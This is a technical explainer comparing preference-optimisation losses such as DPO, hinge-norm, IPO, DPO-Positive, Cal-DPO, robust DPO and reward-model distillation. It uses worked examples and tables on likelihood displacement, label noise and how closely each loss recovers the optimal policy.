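Take a single pair in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, where p is above 0.5 but below 1, and let m be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. With γ = β, the average hinge-norm loss over the labels is

p max(0, 1 − m) + (1 − p) max(0, 1 + m)

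Its minimum follows from looking at three ranges of m:

- Below −1, only the first term is positive. The loss is p(1 − m), which falls as m increases.
- Between −1 and 1, both terms are positive and the loss simplifies to 1 − (2p − 1)m. Because p is above 0.5, this also falls as m increases.
- Above 1, only the second term is positive. The loss is (1 − p)(1 + m), which rises with m.

The minimum is therefore at m = 1 for any value of p. For the logistic loss, the minimum is at the true difference in reward, which is log(p/(1 − p)) under the Bradley–Terry model.

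This matters because π* depends on p. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the target as a ratio:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The table compares the ratio that each loss produces when β = 1 and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. The logistic loss produces the same ratio as π*.

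| Share who prefer y₁ | Logistic margin | Hinge margin | Logistic ratio | Hinge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 99 | 2.7 |

The hinge loss exaggerates weak preferences and understates strong ones, and a smaller β magnifies the error. At β = 0.1, a 55% preference should make y₁ about 7 times as probable as y₂, but hinge-norm makes it about 22,000 times as probable.

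The original three-response example doesn't reveal the problem because its rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so neighbouring responses differ by exactly the hinge loss's margin. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, hinge-norm recovers π* by coincidence. It no longer does if B's reward is lowered from 1 to 0.2. With β = 1, π* then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.16 and 0.63, while hinge-norm gives them 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40.

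In this second case hinge-norm also loses part of the order. People prefer B to A 55% of the time, but the loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards and C's is 1 higher. Each pair's loss on its own is lowest at a margin of 1, but the three pairs can't all have that margin, because if C is 1 above B and B is 1 above A, then C is 2 above A. Once C is 1 above B, raising B and C together relative to A reduces the loss on the A–B pair by 0.10 per unit but increases the loss on the A–C pair by 0.12 per unit, because 12% of labellers prefer A to C. The increase is larger, so A and B stay tied.

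Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved the general result in a related setting, ranking positive items above negative ones. They show that the ideal hinge margins cannot all hold at once for three items with different chances of being positive, and that minimising the pairwise hinge loss can fail to produce the right ranking even with unlimited data. The logistic loss does not have this problem. So the common summary that hinge losses learn the order of responses holds for a single pair, but is only approximately right for a larger set.

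Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probability minimises it on average. *DPO Unchained* (2025) traces DPO's logistic loss to this property. Kim and colleagues construct a family of losses that includes DPO's and prove that π* minimises each one if the policy class is large enough. With every loss in the family, the gradients from opposing labels cancel at a margin from which p can be recovered. The hinge loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, so the information about p is lost.

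Tang and colleagues prove that, for any loss in a broad class that includes the logistic and hinge losses, the policy that minimises the loss is the optimal policy for the reward that minimises the same loss. This does not contradict the point above. The reward that minimises the hinge loss is generally not the true reward, so hinge-norm generally finds the optimal policy for the wrong reward.

When labels are unanimous, DPO's loss has no minimum at any finite margin. The hinge loss has an advantage here because it reaches zero at a margin of 1 and does not push the margin higher. Tang and colleagues describe this as a form of built-in regularisation. However, the developer's choice of threshold sets the size of the resulting margin, and the labels determine only its sign.

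In practice the difference in targets has been hard to detect. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation policies with six losses, including the logistic and hinge losses, over a range of β. The policies reached similar best win rates at similar KL divergences, although the best β varied between losses. Calandriello and colleagues trained policies with the logistic and hinge losses on newly sampled summaries. A language-model judge preferred the hinge-norm policy's summaries to the DPO policy's 51% of the time, well within the variation between runs. Neither experiment measured distance from π*, so they do not show that the hinge loss estimates π* as well as the logistic loss does.

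## Why preferred responses can lose probability, and the losses that prevent it

The DPO and hinge-norm losses depend only on the margin, the gap between two implicit rewards. Training can widen that gap by raising the log-probability of the preferred response, lowering that of the rejected one, or lowering both as long as the rejected response's falls further. In practice, DPO often lowers both, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

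### Two probabilities and one equation

When labellers in the three-response example compare only B and C, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.036 and 0.064 has the same DPO loss as π* at β = 1. The margin between the implicit rewards of B and C is correct, but both rewards are negative, at about −2.13 for B and −1.13 for C. The probability of C has dropped from 0.20 to 0.064, although labellers prefer C to B and π* raises its probability. The average true reward has dropped from 0.70 to 0.16.

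Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, explain that preferred responses can lose probability because matching the preference for a pair gives only one equation for two unknowns, the probabilities of the two responses. They add that these probabilities can rise only until they sum to one, but can shrink towards zero indefinitely while the loss stays at its minimum.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the solutions to this flawed objective give every response in the dataset at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. A low DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that the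 policy solves the intended problem.

None of this determines which solution training will reach. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on the B–C labels would raise C's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave A's unchanged. Training would end at about (0.49, 0.18, 0.33), and C would gain probability. The falls seen in language models therefore depend on shared weights, because a step that lowers one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others.

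### When the preferred response falls

Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that a small DPO step on one pair changes log π_θ(y_w|x) in proportion to

‖s_w‖² − s_w · s_l

The first term comes from raising the preferred response. The second comes from lowering the rejected response, and it reduces the preferred response's probability when the two gradients point in similar directions. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the preferred response loses probability when ρ‖s_l‖ > ‖s_w‖. At ρ = 0.8, this happens if the rejected response's gradient is more than 1.25 times as long as the preferred one's. This condition applies to one step on one pair, and other pairs in the batch can change the outcome.

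*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO can lower the preferred response's probability when that response is similar to the rejected one. In one of its training runs, the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect by running DPO on a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement and allowed a one-token answer. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These figures are averages over ten runs with different prompts. Each run had only one training example, so conflicts between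 examples cannot explain the falls.

Their explanation starts from how a language model scores candidates for the next token. The model takes the dot product of each candidate's vector and a vector for the context, called the hidden embedding. DPO pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token. Any other token whose vector points that way gains probability, even if it means the opposite of the preferred token.

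For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

Here H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over each response's tokens. The score has the same form as the expression from Chen and colleagues, with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts a larger fall.

To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring group they gained probability. Pal and colleagues, who proposed the DPO-Positive loss in 2024, had instead attributed the drop to pairs that differ by only a few edits. In this test, edit distance did not predict the drops, and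 preferred responses gained probability in almost every group chosen by edit distance. This is evidence against edit distance as a general warning sign, though the mechanism Pal and colleagues proposed could still matter for pairs that are nearly identical word for word.

In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. This fits the gradient condition, since a longer response has more terms in its gradient.

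*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from all other responses to the one that was already most likely under the model. In the three-response example that response is A, and the policy that gives A a probability of 0.90 is an extreme case of this effect.

Preferred responses that start to lose probability also tend to keep losing it. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs, or passes through the data. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three.

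### Harmless and harmful falls

Razin and colleagues call a fall in the preferred response's probability benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If "Yes" loses probability to "yes", the fall is benign because the two responses mean the same thing. In the B–C example the fall is harmful because C has a reward of 2 and the probability goes to A, which has a reward of 0.

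Their clearest harmful case involves safety training meant only to make models refuse unsafe prompts. They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled refusals as preferred to compliant answers, using a reward model to break ties. The model already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The same procedure cut it from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model. Refusal rates dropped similarly on test prompts.

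Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses, like the cross-entropy term in SLiC-HF, also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. However, refusal rates fell again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs, so filtering meant discarding most of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that similar pairs may still hold useful information about preferences.

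Outside safety training, many falls in the probability of preferred responses seem to do little damage. Razin and colleagues infer this from DPO's success at improving general instruction following. Pipano and colleagues offer more direct evidence with SquaredPO, a loss that pulls a response's probability back towards its reference value more strongly as it falls. After one epoch, SquaredPO had reduced the falls, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, was 29.2%, against 29.6% for DPO. After four epochs, however, SquaredPO's summaries beat the original model's 51.0% of the time, against only 34.7% for DPO's. SquaredPO also replaces the KL penalty with a different one, so its target is no longer π*.

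Chen and colleagues found a similar divide when they rescaled the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses to keep the preferred response's probability from falling. With DPO on Mistral-7B, rescaling raised the average benchmark score from 24.3 to 36.4. But the unmodified run had failed badly, scoring 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 25%. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO had worked, the gain was 0.5 points.

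### DPO-Positive

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write its loss as the average of

−log σ( r̂_θ(x,y_w) − r̂_θ(x,y_l) − λ max(0, −r̂_θ(x,y_w)) )

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of λ from 5 to 500.

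When the preferred response's implicit reward is zero or more, the loss is the same as DPO's. Below zero, the expression inside σ becomes (1 + λ)r̂_θ(x,y_w) − r̂_θ(x,y_l), so the upward push on the preferred response is 1 + λ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. At λ = 5, this factor is six, so the preferred response's probability rises unless ρ‖s_l‖ is more than six times ‖s_w‖. The rejected response's probability may even rise too, until the preferred response is back at its reference probability.

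In the B–C example, the DPO-Positive penalty rules out the policy that gave A a probability of 0.90. Because 27% of the labels favour B, the penalty applies to B as well as C. The loss is lowest when B and C both have at least their reference probabilities and C's implicit reward is 1 above B's, which leaves A with a probability of at most 0.16. A's probability under π* is 0.18, so DPO-Positive can come close to π* but not match it.

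DPO-Positive does not fix the size of the reward, but it assumes that every response labelled as preferred has a true reward of at least β log Z(x), because the implicit reward of a response under π* is r(x,y) − β log Z(x). In the example, this threshold is 1.03, and B's reward of 1 is just below it.

Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive can still approach its minimum by sending the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever the preferred response's probability is. The penalty discourages a fall in the preferred response's probability, but it sits inside the logistic function, so a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can outweigh it. With λ = 5, an implicit reward of −1 for the preferred response contributes −6 to the function's argument, and an implicit reward of −7 for the rejected response contributes +7, so the total is still positive.

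### Cal-DPO

Cal-DPO gives each implicit reward its own target. Write h_w and h_l for log(π_θ/π_ref) of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss in *Cal-DPO* is the average of

−log σ(h_w − h_l) + (h_w − 1/(2β))² + (h_l + 1/(2β))²

The squared terms pull the preferred response's probability towards e^(1/(2β)) times its reference probability, and the rejected response's probability towards its reference probability divided by the same factor. The factor is 1.65 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. Because the two responses have separate targets, their probabilities are no longer free to rise or fall together, and the margin stays finite even when all the labels agree.

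These targets come from setting the reward to +1/2 for every preferred response and −1/2 for every rejected one. This strong assumption makes every reward difference equal to 1, whether 55% or 99% of people prefer the better response. It also fixes the zero point of the reward, which comparisons cannot determine. Even the true rewards would not work as targets without adjustment. In the three-response example, using C's reward of 2 would require a probability of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48, which is greater than 1. The targets have to be r(x,y)/β − log Z(x), which requires Z(x), the quantity DPO was designed to avoid.

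*Cal-DPO* proves that minimising a version of the loss with the true reward in the squared terms also minimises an upper bound on the KL divergence from π*. That proof does not justify replacing the true reward with +1/2 and −1/2. For the B–C labels, the loss with these targets is lowest at about (0.51, 0.23, 0.26). C now gains probability, but far less than under π*.

The paper's experiments compare Cal-DPO with several other losses. The table gives GPT-4 win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, and the average reward on the film-review task:

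| Loss | TL;DR | Anthropic HH | Film-review reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6% | 59.4% | 0.617 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 55.3% | 55.3% | 0.627 |
| DPO-Positive | 58.8% | 57.9% | 0.632 |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4% | 64.6% | 0.645 |

On TL;DR, the preferred responses' implicit rewards fell below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO, yet Cal-DPO's win rate was less than 2 points higher. Its improvement over DPO was larger on HH. DPO-Positive did slightly better than DPO on TL;DR and slightly worse on HH, so preventing preferred responses from losing probability did not reliably raise win rates.

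The case for Cal-DPO is stronger in mathematics, where the preferred response is often the correct answer and a fall in its probability is more likely to be harmful. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. These results come from the method's own developers and do not measure how close the trained models are to π*.

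### When a fall is correct

*From r to Q* (2024) argues that falling probabilities should be expected. For any policy π, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the reference policy equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative unless the two policies agree. For π* in the three-response example, this average is −0.33. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the reference policy matches the distribution of those responses, their average log-probability must fall when the trained policy differs from the reference.

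In the paper's TL;DR experiment, the preferred responses' implicit rewards fell when supervised fine-tuning came before DPO and stayed above zero when DPO started without it. But prior fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also saw declines in their one-token tests on models without it.

It can also be correct for an individual response to lose probability. People prefer B to A 73% of the time, but at β = 1, π* lowers B's probability from 0.300 to 0.292 because C is better than B. At β = 0.5, π* lowers it to 0.16. In general, π* lowers the probability of any response whose true reward is below β log Z(x), even if people preferred it to a worse response in the dataset.

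Comparisons between B and C cannot show whether C's probability should rise or fall, because that also depends on A's reward. If A's true reward were 3 instead of 0, the optimal policy would be about (0.81, 0.07, 0.12), and C should drop from 0.20 to 0.12. Labellers would still prefer C to B 73% of the time, so the data would look the same. A loss that keeps C's probability from falling is therefore right only if A's reward is low enough. DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO both rely on assumptions to decide which way C should move, but comparisons with A would provide evidence.

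Once labellers compare all three pairs, the assumption becomes a source of error. The table shows the policies that minimise each loss in the original example, with β = 1, λ = 5, labels at their true rates and no restriction on the policy. Probabilities are in the order A, B, C:

| Loss | Labels for B and C only | Labels for all three pairs equally |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Any policy with π(C)/π(B) ≈ 1.81 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), which is π* |
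| DPO-Positive | From (0.16, 0.30, 0.54) to (0.00, 0.36, 0.64) | (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) |
| Cal-DPO | (0.51, 0.23, 0.26) | (0.36, 0.32, 0.31) |

With full comparisons, DPO recovers π*, but both corrected losses keep the trained policy too close to the reference policy. DPO-Positive does this because labellers sometimes prefer A, the worst response, and each such label triggers the penalty for lowering A's probability. Cal-DPO does it because its fixed targets partly cancel when labellers disagree.

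This comparison favours DPO, since real datasets cover few responses and often have one label per pair. A response that loses its only comparison never triggers DPO-Positive's penalty. DPO no longer has a finite best margin for a pair with one label, but Cal-DPO still does.

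## Near-certain or wrong labels: IPO, noise corrections and reward-model targets

A preference label is a single noisy bit of evidence about a reward difference. It records which response someone preferred, but not by how much. If the true difference is 1, as between C and B in the three-response example, 27% of labels favour the worse response. If it is 5, fewer than 1% do, and it takes about 150 labels on average to see the first such label. DPO estimates the difference from how often labels disagree, so its estimate is unreliable when disagreement is too rare to measure or when some of it comes from mistakes.

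### Why β does not limit the margin

DPO has no finite best margin for a pair whose labels all agree. This is always the case with one label and often the case with a few. If 80% of people prefer one response, two labels agree 68% of the time, three 52% and five 33%.

Raising β does not solve this, even though β controls the penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the DPO loss, β is only a scale factor. The margin is β times the log-ratio gap h_w − h_l, where h is log(π_θ/π_ref) for each response. A margin of 5 requires a gap of 50 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 5 at β = 1, and in both cases a margin of 6 gives a lower loss. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove the general result for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own parameter. For any β above zero, minimising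 the loss drives every gap to infinity and the probability of every rejected response to zero, though a larger β can slow this process.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) argues that RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularise its reward model. The reward model therefore never fits the labels perfectly, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model.

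They demonstrated the problem with three responses, a uniform reference policy and one label per pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a at every regularisation strength they tried. A second experiment was meant to show DPO eliminating a response that never wins, but the dataset printed in the paper has two labels, which favour opposite responses in the same pair. Both DPO and IPO would stay at the reference policy on those labels, so the reported curves must come from different data.

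### IPO

The alternative that Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They start from an objective general enough to include RLHF. It chooses the policy π that maximises

(average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))) − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y comes from π, y′ comes from the policy μ that generated the dataset's responses, Ψ is any increasing function, and τ plays the role of β. If Ψ(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), then under the Bradley–Terry model the first term is the average reward minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. But log-odds go to infinity as p approaches 1, and no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward. IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so the reward cannot exceed 1.

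The policy that maximises this objective has the same form as π*, with a different reward:

π_IPO(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(w(x,y)/τ)

where w(x,y) is the average probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO in these terms, as RLHF with an average preference probability for a reward. This target makes sense even if preferences run in cycles and no Bradley–Terry reward exists.

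IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each preference pair, it minimises

(h_w − h_l − 1/(2τ))²

The target for the log-ratio gap is 1/(2τ), or 5 when τ = 0.1. At that gap, the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one is e⁵ ≈ 148 times what it was under the reference policy. The target can be derived from a case with two responses that are equally likely under μ. If people always prefer y₁, its average preference probability is 3/4, because it always beats y₂ and ties with itself. The average for y₂ is 1/4, and dividing the difference of 1/2 by τ gives 1/(2τ).

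If labels disagree, their squared losses pull in opposite directions, and the average loss is lowest at a gap of (p − 1/2)/τ. IPO therefore retains information about p that the hinge loss discards:

| Share who prefer y₁ | IPO gap, τ = 0.1 | DPO gap, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 46.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | infinite |

Azar and colleagues prove that π_IPO alone minimises the average loss if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ and if μ can produce exactly the same responses as the reference policy.

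In the original three-response example, with μ equal to the reference policy, the average preference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. At τ = 0.1, π_IPO is (0.03, 0.18, 0.79), while π* at β = 0.1 gives C almost all the probability. But equal values of τ and β don't regularise equally strongly, because the probabilities span 0.41 and the rewards span 2. At τ = 0.2, π_IPO is (0.17, 0.30, 0.52), very close to the (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) of π* at β = 1. So in this example, changing the regularisation strength removes most of the difference between the two targets. The difference matters more when some preferences are nearly certain, because moving from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the probability.

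If the pairs are independent draws from μ, then with enough data and an unrestricted policy, IPO and DPO put the implicit rewards in the same order and disagree only about how far apart they are. This is because, at the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's average predicted chance of winning must equal its actual average, and the predicted average rises with the response's own implicit reward. Azar and colleagues, however, report a case in which the two methods choose different responses. People prefer the fourth of four responses to each of the others 75% of the time, and IPO favours it. Azar and colleagues report that DPO favours the first, which beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the third and fourth. The fourth response's average chance of winning is 0.69 and the first's is 0.50, so with the example's uniform reference policy, both methods should favour the fourth.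 The reported DPO policy therefore cannot be the one that minimises the DPO loss under independent draws.

Fisch and colleagues raise a different objection. Suppose that a is labelled better than b, and b better than c, but a and c are not compared. At τ = 0.1, IPO puts a gap of 5 between each labelled pair, and so 10 between a and c. Adding a label that prefers a to c shrinks their gap to 6.7, although it should strengthen the case for a. But 6.7 is the right answer for IPO's objective. If a always beats b and c, and b always beats c, their average preference probabilities under a uniform μ are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The difference between a and c is 2/3, and dividing by 0.1 gives 6.7. The earlier gap of 10 was wrong because the data had no comparison of a with c.

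IPO has two other limits. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from the reference policy, so preferred responses can still lose probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. In the earlier example of a long preferred summary and a short rejected one, with log-probabilities of −90 and −60, IPO at τ = 0.1 only narrows the difference from 30 to 25. This is a failure only if the goal is to rank responses correctly, since a policy that stays near its reference will often keep some of the reference's ordering.

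### Flipped labels

IPO limits how much a unanimous label can change the policy, whether the label is correct or wrong. Noise corrections model errors explicitly, usually by assuming that a label drawn from people's true preferences is reversed with the same probability ε < 1/2 for every pair.

Write m for the margin and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

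(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing. For a pair with one label, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 when ε = 0.1. Conservative DPO therefore has a finite target margin, as IPO does.

It does not undo the noise, however. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a different loss, robust DPO, which subtracts the reversed term and rescales the result:

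[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, average the numerator over the possible flip. With probability 1 − ε the label is intact and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m). With probability ε the label is reversed, which swaps m and −m and gives (1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m). In the average, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and leave

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m)

Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(m), the DPO loss on the clean label, so the robust DPO loss is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss.

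Suppose that 90% of people prefer y₁ and 10% of labels are flipped, so that 82% of the recorded labels favour y₁. The correct margin is 2.20. The table shows the margin that minimises each loss with ε = 0.1:

| Loss | Many noisy labels for the pair | One label for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.52 | infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | infinite |

With many labels, the flips have already moved the recorded share towards 50%, and conservative DPO moves it further. Robust DPO recovers the correct margin.

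With one label per pair, robust DPO makes the original problem worse. Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, its loss simplifies to

ℓ(m) − mε/(1 − 2ε)

As the margin grows, DPO's loss approaches zero, but robust DPO's loss falls without limit. Robust DPO's gradient weight is DPO's plus ε/(1 − 2ε), which adds 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. At a margin of 3, DPO's weight is only 0.05, while robust DPO's is still 2.05 at ε = 0.4. Robust DPO's margins stay finite only if there are opposing labels for the same pair, or for similar pairs that share the network's weights.

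Removing the bias also increases the variance. For a given true label, random flips give robust DPO's loss a standard deviation of 0.375 times the size of the margin at ε = 0.1, and 2.45 times at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues prove bounds for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to a normalising constant. If the data cover those features well, the bound on the estimation error is 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large as for DPO on clean labels. Matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. Their bound for neural networks includes a term that does not vanish as data accumulate.

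To test the method, they again used film reviews and GPT-2-large. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO on the noisy labels reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The other methods scored lower on the noisy labels, with SLiC at 0.90, DPO at 0.88, conservative DPO at 0.83 and IPO at 0.82. Applying the same correction to the reward model used for PPO raised the final policy's reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

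This is good evidence that the correction works when the noise matches its assumptions. The HH dataset is a harder test because nobody knows its flip rate. With ε set to 0.1 and Llama-2-7B as the starting model, robust DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. Neither experiment shows which policy is closest to π*, and robust DPO pushes margins further than DPO on the same labels.

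The flip rate is also hard to estimate. If 82% of labels favour y₁, this could mean that 82% of people prefer it, or that 90% do and a tenth of the labels are wrong. The two explanations imply different optimal policies, but labels for a single pair are not enough to tell which is right. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known, and choose it by cross-validation in practice. The error rate is also unlikely to be the same for every pair, since people probably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality.

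### Matching a reward model's scores

A reward model can supply what a single label lacks, which is an estimate of the size of the difference. In reward-model distillation, Fisch and colleagues train the policy to reproduce the reward model's score differences. For each pair, they minimise

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − m)²

where m is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The target is finite whenever the scores are. They prove that if the scores are the true rewards and the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss is π*. No Bradley–Terry assumption is necessary once the reward is known. The pairs also need no human labels, so developers can score as many as they like before training begins. IPO corresponds to the special case in which every preferred response scores a fixed amount more than the rejected one.

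The reward model usually learns from the same labels that DPO would use, but it generalises from them differently. It can be larger than the policy, developers can regularise it separately, and it can use similar pairs to estimate that one response is only slightly better than another.

The policy also reproduces the reward model's errors, and a small β magnifies them. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in a score difference changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. To guard against such errors, Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that uses several reward models.

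Their main experiment tested whether distillation helps when the training pairs are misleading. They trained an oracle reward model on TL;DR and relabelled the dataset with it, so that they knew the true reward. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. They trained a new reward model on each set and distilled it into a policy.

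Distillation earned more oracle reward than DPO or IPO in the sets where longer summaries won half the time or less, and in those where they won more than 60% of the time. The new reward model was trained on the same biased labels as DPO, so these gains came from how the labels were used. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which no bias was deliberately added, distillation made little difference. The distilled policy beat the SFT model 65.6% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. In direct comparisons between the two policies, each won 48.2% of the time and the rest were ties.

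Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, generalise this approach. NVIDIA had first used reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) in 2024 to train Nemotron-4 340B, a large language model. RPO minimises a distance between the margin m and a scaled score difference, s = η(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where η sets the scale. The paper compares two distances:

- The squared distance, (m − s)²/2, is distillation again. Its gradient with respect to the margin is m − s.
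- The backward KL distance converts both numbers to preference probabilities, σ(m) and σ(s), and measures the KL divergence between them. Its gradient is σ(m) − σ(s).

Both distances are lowest when m = s, but they respond differently to errors in the scores. Suppose the correct difference is 5 and the reward model gives 10. At a margin of 5, the squared distance has a gradient of −5, which pushes the margin strongly away from the correct value. The KL gradient is only −0.007, because differences of 5 and 10 both imply a preference probability above 99%. For the same reason, the KL distance is slow to correct the margin when a large score difference is accurate.

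The earlier losses are special cases of RPO. With the KL distance, RPO becomes DPO when s is infinite for every pair, and conservative DPO when s is log((1 − ε)/ε). With the squared distance and s fixed at 1/2, it becomes IPO.

Sun and colleagues compared these losses with a known reward. They treated NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, sampled responses to 120,000 prompts from an SFT model, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random one. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, according to the same judge, on held-out prompts of the same kind:

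| Loss | Information per pair | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Label | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, backward KL | True score difference | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared | True score difference | 63.3% | 72.1% |

Even with perfect scores, RPO did not improve on DPO. One likely reason is that the labels always agreed with the scores, so DPO could keep widening the margins. This raises the win rate, which ignores the KL penalty, as long as the responses improve. The scores give RPO a finite target, which limits how far its policy moves. The experiment shows that DPO is good at producing responses the judge prefers, but not that it estimates π* better than RPO does.

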